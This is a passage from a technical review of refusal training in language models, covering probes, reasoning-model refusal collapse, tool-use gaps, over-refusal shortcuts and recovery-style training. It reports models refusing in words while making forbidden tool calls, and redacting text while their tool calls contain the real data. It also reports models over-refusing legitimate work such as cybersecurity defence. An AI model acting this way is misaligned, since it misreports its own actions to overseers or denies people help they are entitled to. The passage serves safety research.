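After fine-tuning on harmful data, a model might comply with harmful requests because it no longer distinguishes them internally from harmless ones. Tian and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on harmful data. They then trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to separate 300 harmful requests from 300 harmless ones using the model's internal activations at the last token of the prompt, before it had written anything.

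In the later layers, the probes reached an AUC above 0.97. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful request higher than a randomly chosen benign one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same three models complied with between 97% and 98.5% of the harmful requests in a cybersecurity test. They still contained the information needed to tell the requests apart, but it no longer led to refusals.

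Tian and colleagues trained new probes for each version of a model, so the result doesn't show that the original safety mechanism survived. A probe may also pick up differences in topic or wording that had no effect on whether the model refused. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that these models complied because they no longer represented the distinction at all.

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before their answer, so researchers can track when a refusal disappears. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse, and applied it at each token of the reasoning. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted probability of refusal rose and then levelled off near the level seen in well-aligned models. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, where the model writes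 a fixed sequence that closes the reasoning. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

The probe may, however, have learned partly to detect harmful subjects, because its refusal examples came from a set of harmful requests and its other examples came from ordinary conversations. In that case, the high scores during reasoning would reflect the subject of the request and be weaker evidence that the model was going to refuse. An intervention provides stronger evidence. Yin and colleagues identified a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information between token positions, that lowered the refusal score at the end of the reasoning. Disabling about 3% of the heads brought the harmful-response rate below 10%, so those heads did affect what the models wrote.

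The end of the reasoning matters for refusal training because a reply can also change direction there. A model can reason towards a refusal and then answer the request. The leaflet example in the table is the reverse, with the disallowed content in the reasoning and a refusal in the answer. Yin and colleagues leave fake refusals out of their analysis, so their results don't measure how often that happens.

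### Refusing in words while calling a tool

An assistant with tools can act as well as write. It acts through tool calls, which are structured text naming a function and its inputs, such as a mailing function with a message and a list of recipients. Other software then runs the function. The pattern behind clean refusals comes from prose in the pretraining data, so there is little reason to expect it to control tool calls equally well.

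*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, with simulated tools in fields such as finance, law and pharmaceuticals. Fixed rules marked certain tool calls as forbidden, mostly because they accessed sensitive data. Under system prompts that stressed safety, models attempted a forbidden call but refused the request in their final message, without revealing the planted personal data, 219 times in roughly 4,500 runs. Every model did this at least once under those prompts.

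Under those safety prompts, the share of written refusals accompanied by a forbidden tool call ranged from 1.0% for Claude to 31.3% for DeepSeek V3.2. When the system prompt encouraged tool use instead, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused in text. Some of its messages also replaced sensitive details with "[REDACTED]" while its tool calls contained the real values.

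Cartagena and Teixeira score the text only after all the tool calls have finished. If the civics assistant looked up a list of voters over 65, saw what it was and then declined to write to them, the lookup could still count as a forbidden call, even though the refusal prevented anything worse. That is a failure if the policy forbids the lookup, but it differs from refusing first and sending the leaflet anyway. Five of the seven disallowed scenarios in each field also used manipulative framing, so the rates don't describe ordinary traffic. The rules for forbidden calls also flagged 14.2% of DeepSeek's runs on legitimate requests, so some of its cases may be false alarms.

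*Before Retrieval Begins* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) tested models with plain harmful requests and a single tool that fetches a web page. Across seven undamaged open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, 33.6% of the calls made for harmful requests came with a written refusal in the same turn. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gave five open models harmful requests in plain chat and, in separate runs, matching requests with tools available. It then checked whether the requests refused in chat led to unsafe calls when the models had tools.

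The three studies answer different questions because their percentages start from different groups:

| Study | Starting group | What the percentage counts | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartagena and Teixeira | Runs that end in a written refusal | Runs in which the model also attempted a forbidden call | 1.0–31.3% with safety prompts |
| Nawal and colleagues | Tool calls made for harmful requests | Calls with a written refusal in the same turn | 0–46.6% |
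| Gupta and colleagues | Harmful requests refused in chat | Requests that led to an unsafe call in a separate run | 9.8–51.9% |

Only the first two rows describe a refusal and a tool call in the same run. The third shows that refusing in chat does not reliably predict behaviour with tools, although part of the difference may come from wording, because the tool versions of the prompts named specific tools.

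A low rate can also mean that a model seldom uses tools. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, Command R 7B called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every call was unsafe. In *Mind the GAP*, Claude made no tool calls in 74% of its runs with a neutral system prompt. Among runs with at least one call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time.

A model can write a harmful reply without calling a tool. In the study by Nawal and colleagues, Mistral-7B fetched the page for 7.8% of the harmful requests, but 64.5% of its replies without a call were harmful. The tool could only read pages, so the harm was in what the model wrote. A call to a tool that sends messages or makes payments could itself cause harm.

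Gupta and colleagues also looked for an internal cause. They measured each model's refusal signal along an estimated direction in its activations that separated harmful from benign requests in chat. The signal was weaker with tools than in chat in four of the five models, and a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls in all five. Restoring the signal to its chat level eliminated 90% of unsafe calls in Gemma, which had few to begin with, but only 13–34% in the other four models, so a weak refusal signal explains only part of the problem. In every model, most of the improvement came from making no call rather than a safe one.

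Nawal and colleagues tested whether training on ordinary refusals generalises well enough to close this gap. They fine-tuned each of their seven models on 80 harmful requests with plain-text refusals and 80 ordinary instruction-reply pairs, none of which contained tool calls. The share of new harmful requests that led to a tool call fell from 70.3% to 50.7% in Llama-3.1-8B, from 84.5% to 29.7% in Hermes-3 and from 89.9% to 28.4% in Mistral-Nemo-12B. All three still used the tool for at least 94.9% of harmless requests.

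Training a model to refuse in text can therefore also make it refuse actions that the training data never mentions, but even the three models where this worked best still made many harmful calls. Training impaired tool use in the other four models, so they gave no clean result. Llama-3.2-3B made fewer harmful calls, but it also used the tool for only 80.7% of harmless requests, down from 100%. Qwen2.5-7B began to repeat tool-call tokens, and Granite-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool for harmless requests. Nawal and colleagues trained each model only once, with the same recipe, so another recipe might have produced a clean result in more of them.

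## How refusal examples teach wording instead of meaning

A refusal example doesn't show which feature of the request called for the refusal. If every request in the refusal data contains a certain word, that word predicts refusal just as well as harmful intent does, so a model that reacts to the word can reach the same loss as one that reacts to the intent. Researchers call a rule such as "refuse if the word appears" a shortcut, because it fits the training data but fails on other requests.

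### Four requests to the civics assistant

Suppose the developers of the civics assistant collect several hundred requests for targeted persuasion, all containing the word "persuade", and pair each one with a refusal. The first request below is typical of that data, which contains nothing like the other three.

| Request | The policy, based on intent | Rule based on "persuade" | Rule based on topic |
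|---|---|---|---|
| "Write a leaflet to persuade pensioners that Measure 4 will cost them their homes." | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| "What arguments do the two campaigns use to persuade voters on Measure 4?" | Answer | Refuse | Refuse |
| "Write a leaflet to inform pensioners that Measure 4 will cost them their homes." | Refuse | Answer | Refuse |
| "Write a notice to inform voters when the polls close." | Answer | Answer | Refuse |

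All three rules lead the model to refuse the first request, so they have the same loss on the refusal data. A model that learns the rule based on "persuade" wrongly refuses a factual question and wrongly writes the leaflet for anyone who uses "inform" instead.

When the loss is tied, the outcome depends on how training moves the parameters. A toy model with three adjustable weights shows what can happen. It computes a score $z$ and refuses with probability $P$:

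$$z = -4 + a_{\text{topic}}x_{\text{topic}} + a_{\text{word}}x_{\text{word}} + a_{\text{intent}}x_{\text{intent}}, \qquad P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Each $x$ is 1 if the request has that feature (the election as its topic, the word "persuade", harmful intent) and 0 if not. The weights start at zero, so the model initially refuses any request with probability 1.8%. For a refused training request the loss is $-\log P$, and its gradient is

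$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial a_k} = -(1-P)\,x_k$$

Every request in the refusal data has all three features, so each training step changes the three weights by the same amount and they stay equal. If training stops when the score reaches 5 (a refusal probability of 99%), the weights together contribute 9, or 3 each. The question about the campaigns' arguments has two of the three features, so it scores 2 and the model refuses it 88% of the time. The leaflet to "inform" pensioners also scores 2, so the model writes it 12% of the time. The notice about polling hours shares only the topic with the training data, but the model still refuses it 27% of the time. Training only on refusals therefore teaches the model a blend of the three rules, in which every feature that the refused requests share makes refusal more likely.

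Adding answered requests on other subjects, such as recipes, wouldn't change these weights, because all three features are 0 for a recipe and its gradient on each weight is therefore zero. Such examples only help keep the starting score low.

Real networks represent some features more strongly than others, and in the toy model a feature with a value of 2 instead of 1 would contribute four times as much to the score. A single word may be easier to detect than intent, which often depends on the whole request, so the word could well contribute more to the score. Measurements on real models broadly fit the toy model, since refusal rates for toxic requests and for harmless ones with alarming wording rose together as Lu and colleagues trained longer on refusals.

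### What is left of a harmful request without the harm

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, tested whether the harmless parts of refused requests come to cause refusals. They had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request, then rewrite the request, changing only what was needed to remove the harm. For example, a request for steps to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o answered it, and otherwise repeated the process. They call the rewrites they kept "refusal triggers".

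They then trained a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been removed. One run used only harmful requests paired with refusals. Another added harmless requests paired with answers, and weighted the refusals at 0.2 and the answers at 0.8 in the loss. They also had GPT-4o reword the triggers at three levels, each further from the original. The table shows the percentage of requests that each model refused.

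| Test requests | Before training | Refusals only | Refusals and answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal triggers | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 |
| Same content in other words | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 |
| One element may be dropped | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 |
| Any elements may be dropped | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 |

The model trained on refusals alone refused almost everything, including the most distant rewordings, so its results are little help in identifying specific cues. In the mixed run, rewording the same content made almost no difference, while dropping content lowered the refusal rate by up to 26 points. So the cue was often broader than a particular word. The model had tied refusal to the subject and events of the harmful requests, which are part of their meaning but not what made them harmful.

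A second experiment trained Llama 2 on refusals that follow a short compliant opening. The refusal rate for triggers rose from 22.2% to 94.7% after training on refusals alone, and to 66.9% when the training data also included answered requests. For the most distant rewordings, the rates were 61.9% and 31.7%, so here the effect weakened with distance even without answered requests in the training data.

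Triggers don't explain all the over-refusal that Xue and colleagues found. When they trained the Llama 3 model on refusals and about 22,000 ordinary examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, its refusal rate on a set of school maths problems rose from 0% to 95.8%. A Qwen2.5 model's rate rose from 0% to 30.4%. Word problems about prices and apples have little in common with requests for help with crime, so much of this looks like a general rise in refusals. Xue and colleagues counted refusals with a phrase list, but errors in that method could hardly account for increases this large.

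They also compared the models' internal activations. Harmless requests that the trained Llama 2 model refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered. This fits their explanation, but the triggers are themselves edited copies of harmful requests, so a request that is close to the triggers is usually close to the harmful requests too.

### Training on refusals alone

The toy model predicts that refusal-only training will raise refusals wherever requests share features with the training data. A baseline experiment in *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal* (Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives an idea of how large this effect can be. The paper presents a different method, intended to make models refuse one category of request and answer the rest. For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned six Llama and Gemma chat models on about 700 harmful requests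 from a single category, each paired with a stock refusal, and did this separately for each of five categories. None of the 30 runs included an answered request in the training data.

The trained models refused 93–100% of new harmful requests in the target category. They also refused between 18.6% and 99.2% of 500 harmless requests, compared with 0.4–1.4% before training. The 18.6% came from Gemma-3-4B trained on hate speech, and the next lowest rate among the 30 combinations was 57.0%. A developer who tested only harmful requests would have rated almost all of these models close to perfect.

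Kasliwal and colleagues conclude that the training made the model more likely to refuse requests in general, well beyond the target category. Shared wording may also have contributed. The harmful requests in their dataset are altered versions of harmless ones. For example, "Write three adjectives that describe a day" has a counterpart that asks for three insults. A model could learn to refuse this kind of short writing task without becoming more likely to refuse requests in general. Results on the harmless test set don't distinguish between the two explanations.

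The results for Gemma-3-4B also show a pattern that the paper doesn't discuss:

| Training category | Harmful requests refused before training | Harmless requests refused after training |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Crime | 34.8% | 57.0% |
| Sexual content | 8.0% | 68.6% |
| Health advice | 4.6% | 83.4% |
| Legal advice | 1.0% | 90.8% |

Refusals spread further to other requests when the model was trained to refuse a category it had previously refused less often. A plausible reason is that the gradient is smaller when a model already tends to refuse, and smaller changes to the model have less effect on other requests. But this pattern comes from one model and five categories, with one run for each. The larger Llama models refused around 92% or more of the harmless requests in every category, so their results can't confirm it.

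### Refusals among people defending computer systems

Deployed assistants learn from far more varied data and don't refuse almost every request, but they can still turn away legitimate users whose work involves alarming vocabulary. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 prompts from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The students had sent the prompts to three 2024 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. All the prompts came from defenders, but the models refused 291 of them (12.2%). They refused 30.5% of prompts containing one of 11 attack terms, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72.

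These rates imply that only about 120 prompts contained a listed term, and that those prompts account for roughly 37 of the 291 refusals. The vocabulary effect is large where it applies, but most refusals happened without any of the listed words. This helps explain why, despite this effect, a classifier that used only attack terms and claims of authorisation predicted refusals little better than chance (AUC 0.572), while one that used numerical representations of the whole prompt reached 0.827. Words that appear in 5% of prompts can't predict most refusals, however strongly each one matters. Campbell and colleagues conclude that the models respond more to closeness in meaning to harmful requests than to individual keywords, which resembles what Xue and colleagues found with reworded triggers.

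The study's method of counting refusals may inflate the ratio. It counts a reply as a refusal if it matches any of a list of patterns, including "potentially malicious" and "could be used for". A helpful answer about a suspicious file might well contain either phrase, and is more likely to when the question mentions attacks. In a check of 200 replies, the patterns marked 50% as refusals and human readers marked 35%. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a summary for Scale Labs, describes the 12.2% as outright refusals, but the study's figure also includes soft refusals and vague answers.

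Even with perfect counting, the study couldn't show that refusal training caused the pattern. The researchers observed finished models and did not vary the training data, which isn't public for the commercial models. Those models also went through other kinds of training after SFT. Prompts that mention payloads also differ in substance from prompts that don't. Some may be riskier, and a model that judged risk well would refuse those more often too. Campbell contrasts the high refusal rates for tasks such as malware analysis with the absence of refusals for log analysis, which involves little attack vocabulary. But system hardening, which mostly means securing configurations, had the highest refusal rate of any task (43.8%), and it doesn't obviously need attack vocabulary either.

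The closest thing to an experiment in the paper tested claims of authorisation. The models refused 21.8% of prompts in which students made such claims, for example by saying they were on the defending team. When the researchers rewrote these prompts without the claims but kept the attack terms, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. So the models reacted to wording that should, if anything, have counted in the user's favour. The researchers did not run an equivalent test that removed the attack terms and kept the task the same.

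### Whether more varied refusals would be enough

A developer might reply that all this is a fault of narrow data. If the harmful requests used many different words, no single word would predict refusal, and the model would have to learn what they have in common. This is partly right. In the toy model, suppose that the refused requests vary so much in wording that only topic and intent recur. Those two weights then share the total of 9, at 4.5 each, and the refusal probabilities change as follows:

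| Request | All refused requests contain "persuade" | Refused requests vary in wording |
|---|---|---|
| Leaflet to persuade pensioners (refuse) | 99% | 99% |
| Leaflet to inform pensioners (refuse) | 88% | 99% |
| Question about the campaigns' arguments (answer) | 88% | 62% |
| Notice about polling hours (answer) | 27% | 62% |

Varying the wording of the refused requests stops a user from getting the leaflet by writing "inform", and it makes the model less likely to refuse a factual question because of one word. But the model now links refusal to the topic as well as the intent, instead of to "persuade", so it refuses the harmless notice more often than before. Adding more refused requests about the election can't fix this, however varied they are, because they all share the topic.

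Developers can also vary the refusals instead of the requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, varying only the replies to the harmful requests. When those replies opened with a stock refusal and then gave reasons, Llama-3.1-8B fully answered 39% of the harmless but alarming requests in XSTest. When the replies gave only reasons, it answered 71%. It answered 80% when those reasons named the requested action and 66% when they referred to "such a request".

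This experiment holds the requests fixed, so it shows that the form of the reply affects which requests a model later refuses. A likely explanation is that a stock refusal is the same for every request, so the model can predict it from any cue that signals refusal, but it has to use the content of the request to predict a reason that names counterfeiting. But training on specific reasons also slightly raised compliance with harmful requests, from 2% to 4% on one set and from 2% to 5% on another. Even the best version failed to fully answer a fifth of the harmless requests.

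Varied training data hasn't removed the problem either. Lu and colleagues drew their toxic requests from a broad collection, and their models still over-refused. The ordinary examples in their mix may have included a few answered requests that resembled the refused ones, since a large mix often contains some by chance. That would help explain why models trained on such mixes refuse far less than those trained on refusals alone.

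Adding an answered request close to the boundary changes which models the loss can distinguish. If the training data includes the question about the campaigns' arguments with a proper answer, a model that refuses it 88% of the time has a loss of 2.1 on the choice between answering and refusing, while a model that refuses it 1% of the time has a loss of 0.01. Because the question has the topic and the word but not the harmful intent, its gradient lowers the weights on the topic and the word and leaves the weight on intent unchanged. Xue and colleagues build such examples from their triggers, and López-Ávila and colleagues use answered political requests in the same way.

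## Training on the middle and the end of a reply

Answered requests near the boundary change which requests a model refuses, but their targets still start at the first word of the reply. Developers can also place a target further in, in a context that ordinary refusals never visit. Qi and colleagues show the need for this with an extreme case. Let $h$ be a harmful answer to a request $x$, and suppose that refusal training has brought the probability of its first token to 0 but left the probability of everything after it at 1:

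$$p_\theta(h \mid x) = p_\theta(h_1 \mid x) \times p_\theta(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1) = 0 \times 1 = 0$$

The whole answer has probability 0, so the model looks safe in any test that lets it write from the beginning. But if the first token appears, the model completes the answer every time. The "However" example has the same two factors, preceded by a refusal sentence.

### Recovery examples

A recovery example begins the reply with disallowed content and trains the model to switch to a refusal. For the civics assistant, the context would be the leaflet request plus the first few words of the leaflet, and the target would be "I can't write a message aimed at pensioners' fears." Ordinary refusal data doesn't train the model's prediction at this point in the reply. The recovery example strongly pushes down the probability of the leaflet's next word because that word is very likely after the words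 before it.

Qi and colleagues built such examples automatically from 256 harmful requests. Each request had a refusal $r$ from Llama-2-7B-Chat and a harmful answer $h$ from a copy of that model with its safeguards removed. Every time training used a request, it drew a number $k$, which was 0 half the time and otherwise anywhere from 1 to 100. The model then learned to write the refusal after the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer:

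$$L(\theta) = -0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] - 0.8\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

The second term covers ordinary requests $x'$ with replies $y'$ written by the original model, to preserve its other behaviour. Half of the safety examples have no harmful opening, so recovery from one gets only about a tenth of the total weight.

For each of 330 new harmful requests, the researchers then began the reply with part of a harmful answer and let each model continue. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful response.

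| Harmful tokens at the start | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 | 57.0% | 4.5% |

General quality fell slightly. On AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares replies with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate dropped from 51.8% to 49.5%.

This 2024 result comes from one model with 7 billion parameters that had already been through safety training. All four test lengths fall within the 1 to 100 tokens used in training, so the table doesn't show what happens after a longer bad start. The judge scored harm from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful, so the rates leave out replies with milder harm.

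Recovery training helped less when an attacker optimised the wording of the requests, reducing the harmful-response rate on the same benchmark only from 36.5% to 18.4%. It also partly protected the model against the effects of later fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on an ordinary summarisation dataset, the original model gave harmful replies to 23.4% of harmful requests and the recovery-trained model to 2.1%. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the rates were 88.9% and 55.2%.

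### Keeping the harmful opening out of the loss

The loss above includes the refusal but masks the $k$ harmful tokens before it by setting the switch $m_j$ to 0 for those tokens. Without the mask, half of the safety examples would train the model to open with a refusal and the other half to open with a harmful answer. A model that fitted these data perfectly would therefore start to comply with about half of the harmful requests and only then refuse.

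This mistake is easy to make, because a recipe that scores everything the assistant writes would also score the harmful opening. A developer has to mark where the target begins in each recovery example.

Masking removes the loss term that would directly make the opening more likely, but it doesn't make the opening less likely. The examples with $k = 0$ are the ones that train the model to refuse from the first word.

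### Refusing from any position

Each recovery example contains just one switch from harmful text to a refusal. Qi and colleagues went through their 256 requests ten times, so with a harmful opening half the time, the model saw about 1,280 switches in all. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* (2024) adds a second loss that trains a switch at every position of the harmful answer. Its method, decoupled refusal training (DeRTa), has this objective:

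$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k})\big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log p_\theta(\text{“sorry”} \mid x, h_{<t})\Big]$$

The first loss term uses a recovery example in which the harmful answer is cut off at a random point. The second raises the probability of the word "sorry" after every prefix of the harmful answer, so a 200-token answer gives 200 training examples of switching to a refusal. Neither term trains the model to produce the harmful tokens.

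The researchers trained base models on 3,000 harmful requests and 60,000 ordinary examples, then judged the replies to six kinds of adversarial test by hand. These are the harmful-response rates for Llama 3 70B:

| Training | Requests disguised as coding tasks | Average of four tests that change only the request | Average of two tests with access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 86.0% | 63.6% | 84.5% |
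| Recovery examples | 88.0% | 55.8% | 30.5% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 28.0% | 17.6% | 8.5% |
| Both | 21.5% | 11.8% | 3.0% |

Recovery examples alone helped a lot in the last column, which includes a test where the model continues a harmful text, much as in the training data. They did not help with requests disguised as coding tasks, where the harmful content appears partway through a program. So a model can learn to recover from the kind of bad start it was trained on without learning to recover from others.

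The paper also partially replicates the work of Qi and colleagues by running their recipe as a baseline on Llama 3 70B. On the text-continuation test, the harmful-response rate was 95.0% after ordinary refusal training, 25.0% with that recipe and 4.0% with DeRTa. On the disguised coding tasks, every baseline, including that recipe, had a rate of at least 73.0%.

Part of DeRTa's advantage could come from making the model readier to refuse in general. The sum over positions starts at $t = 1$, before any harmful text, so training also raises the probability of "sorry" straight after the request. The over-refusal rate on XSTest did rise from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest examples to the training data reduced over-refusal on the remaining examples to 18.0%, while the average harmful-response rate rose only from 8.8% to 13.2%, compared with 70.6% for ordinary refusal training. Most of the safety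 gain therefore doesn't depend on refusing harmless requests, though the 18.0% probably understates over-refusal because the training and test examples came from the same collection.

AlpacaEval consists of ordinary instructions, so it would probably not have revealed this problem. Developers who use recovery examples need to test separately whether the model refuses harmless requests that sound alarming. Xue and colleagues also found heavy over-refusal after training Llama 2 on refusals that follow a compliant opening.

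A refusal partway through a reply can come too late. If the civics assistant writes half the leaflet and then apologises, $V$ is already 1. *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* checked for this with a stricter measure that counted a reply as safe only if it contained no harmful steps or information. The results barely changed, so the trained model almost always stopped before giving any harmful content.

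### Deleting the bad start

A system can also remove what the model has already written. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, trained models to produce a special reset token when a reply turns unsafe and then begin again. The software discards everything up to the reset and returns only the new reply. For an unsafe answer $h$ and a safe reply $r$, the SFT loss is

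$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(\text{reset}, r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(r \mid x)\big]$$

The mask again covers the unsafe opening. An opening goes into the training data only if a safety classifier judges it unsafe, so the cut isn't fully random. Without this check, the model would learn to reset before it had written anything unsafe.

Teaching the models to reset with SFT alone reduced unsafe replies only slightly. On 1,033 harmful requests, the share of unsafe replies was 4.8% for Llama-3-8B, compared with 5.3% after ordinary SFT, and 9.0% for Gemma-2-2B, compared with 10.6%. The models had barely learned to reset, with Llama doing so in 0.2% of its replies and Gemma in 2.4%. Zhang and colleagues report that, for the same reason, SFT alone also gave only limited protection against attacks.

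This result contrasts with the large effect that Qi and colleagues got from SFT. One plausible reason is that a chat model already gives "I cannot" a fair probability in many contexts, whereas a reset token is new and the model has to learn it from scratch. It may also matter that Zhang and colleagues started from base models and that only about 10% of their data concerned safety. The comparison at least shows that putting the right target in the right context doesn't guarantee that a model learns it.

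Adding DPO lowered the unsafe rate to 1.5% for Llama and 6.1% for Gemma, compared with 5.2% and 10.8% after ordinary SFT and DPO. With DPO added, Llama reset in 49.9% of its replies and Gemma in 60.6%. One kind of DPO preference pair favours an unsafe opening followed by a reset and a safe reply over the complete unsafe answer. Another favours a safe reply over one that starts safely, resets and turns unsafe.

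DPO needs no separate mask for the opening, because both replies in a pair share it. The loss depends on the difference

$$\log p_\theta(h_{\le k}, \text{reset}, r \mid x) - \log p_\theta(h_{\le k}, h_{>k} \mid x)$$

and $\log p_\theta(h_{\le k} \mid x)$ appears in both terms and cancels. What remains compares the reset and the safe reply with the rest of the unsafe answer, in the same context. SFT has no such comparison. But since DPO also added further training, the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the rejected replies themselves.

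The benefit of backtracking was clearest when the model sampled tokens at random instead of always choosing the most likely one. Random sampling raised Llama's unsafe rate from 5.2% to 14.4% without backtracking and from 1.5% to 2.8% with it. With ten attempts per request, at least one reply was unsafe for 66% of requests without backtracking and 16% with it. One would expect the method to help most here, since random sampling produces more bad starts.

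Many of the resets were unnecessary. Llama reset in about half its replies to harmful requests, although only about 5% of the baseline's replies were unsafe, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the models sometimes discarded harmless text. On these requests, users waited about a second longer for the first useful word. The models almost never reset in evaluations unrelated to safety. The researchers used the same classifier, Llama Guard 2, to choose the training data and to grade the replies, so the scores may partly reflect that classifier's particular criteria for unsafe text.

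Later work has made the deletion more precise. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) argues that discarding pages of text because of one toxic sentence is wasteful, and lets the model go back to any point and replace only what follows. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) has the model write one token for the type of violation and another for how far to go back.

### Scoring the complete refusal

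SafeHold, developed by Tian and colleagues, targets replies that begin as refusals but go on to comply, whereas recovery examples and resets target replies that start badly. It is for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which may be harmful. At every training step, the company adds two safety losses computed on eight fixed harmful requests that the customer doesn't control.

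The first loss anchors the start of the reply. Let $q_i$ be the original model's distribution over the first token of its reply to request $i$, and $p_i$ the current model's distribution. The loss is the average divergence between them:

$$L_{\text{anchor}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \parallel q_i)$$

The second loss, $L_{\text{path}}$, is the ordinary SFT loss on one complete stock refusal, averaged over its tokens and the eight requests. With $L_{\text{data}}$ for the loss on the customer's data, the full objective is

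$$L = L_{\text{data}} + 0.6\,L_{\text{anchor}} + 1.0\,L_{\text{path}}$$

Tian and colleagues fine-tuned five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on 300 harmful examples and switched parts of the objective on and off. The table gives averages across the models. The harmful-response rates come from three sets of requests for malicious code. The over-refusal results come from XSTest, and the last column comes from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks.

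| Training | Harmful-response rate | Over-refusal | Programming tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original models) | 52.0% | 4.3% | 42.0% |
| Harmful data only | 95.1% | 59.0% | 38.2% |
| With anchoring | 71.9% | 13.6% | 36.7% |
| With the complete refusal | 43.3% | 5.8% | 40.7% |
| With anchoring and the refusal's first token | 61.7% | 4.9% | 41.7% |
| With anchoring and the complete refusal (SafeHold) | 23.1% | 2.7% | 48.4% |

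The last two rows, which are the most relevant to the middle of a reply, differ only in whether the loss includes the refusal tokens after the first. Including them lowered the harmful-response rate by almost 39 percentage points. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate fell from 79.2% to 14.6%. Making the model start with "I'm sorry" is evidently not enough when training on harmful data works against the refusal at every step.

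Some of the other figures should be treated with caution. The models trained only on harmful data complied with 95% of malicious requests, yet fully refused 59% of harmless ones, which is hard to explain. SafeHold scored higher than the original models on programming tasks, although the training data for these runs was general harmful material, not code. Tian and colleagues ran the ablation with a single random seed.

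The results also depend heavily on the weight of $L_{\text{path}}$. Halving the weight from 1.0 to 0.5 raised the average harmful-response rate from 23.1% to 48.5% and average over-refusal to 13.3%. Doubling it to 2.0 raised the two rates to 37.6% and 15.7%. The default weight was the best of the three on the benchmarks used for the main results, so the method may do worse on a new model where nobody has tuned the weight.

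SafeHold's refusal target also leaves out the end marker, so the second loss doesn't directly train the model to stop after the refusal. The judge read whole replies, so the rate that dropped to 23.1% counts both refusals that turn into harmful content and replies that comply from the start. The ablation can't show how much each kind fell.

### After a good refusal

None of these training sets addresses the leaflet reply from the first section, in which the assistant refuses properly and then writes the leaflet. Recovery examples start from disallowed content with no refusal before it, and SafeHold's targets are refusals throughout. If a recipe includes the end marker in the loss, both kinds of data could teach the model to stop after a refusal. But neither includes a target for a reply that has already refused and then begun to comply.

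*Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe* reports the closest test, in which the DeRTa model's replies were made to begin with a refusal and an offer to answer anyway. The model stayed safe on every request tested, which suggests that training on switches elsewhere in a reply can carry over to this case. But aligned chat models already tend to stay safe after a refusal opening, so without the same test on a model trained on ordinary refusals, it's unclear whether DeRTa was responsible.

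A developer could train the missing context directly. What follows is an inference from the loss, not a method that any of these studies tested. Let $r$ be the clean refusal, $b$ a bridge such as "A leaflet of that kind would read as follows", $\ell$ the leaflet, $s$ a return to permitted help, and $e$ the end marker. The loss would be

$$L(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(r, e \mid x) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_j\big[\log p_\theta(s, e \mid x, r, b, \ell_{\le j})\big]$$

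The first term trains the refusal and the decision to stop. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, trains the model to turn back after the bridge and the first $j$ tokens of the leaflet. A suitable $s$ might be "I won't write that leaflet, but I can set out the main arguments for a general audience." The mask covers the bridge and the leaflet. Often $j$ should be 0, so that the model learns to turn back before it has written any of the leaflet.

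In the earlier example, 0.375% of replies still contained "However" followed by the leaflet. Recovery training made failures after a 5-token bad start about fifteen times less likely. If the new target made the leaflet less likely after "However" by the same factor, the 0.375% would fall to about 0.025%. Nobody has shown that the effect would transfer to this case.

The data would also need refusals that continue with an offer such as "However, I can set out the main arguments", and the target would need to include the permitted help that follows. Otherwise the model could learn that any text after a refusal is a mistake and stop offering alternatives.

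Even then, the leaflet would appear only as unscored context, and no example would mark the leaking reply as worse than the clean one. The method also needs a definite point where the reply can turn back. A refusal that leaks a slogan while explaining what is wrong with it has no such point, because the leak may be over by the end of the sentence.

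## Penalising the leaking continuation directly

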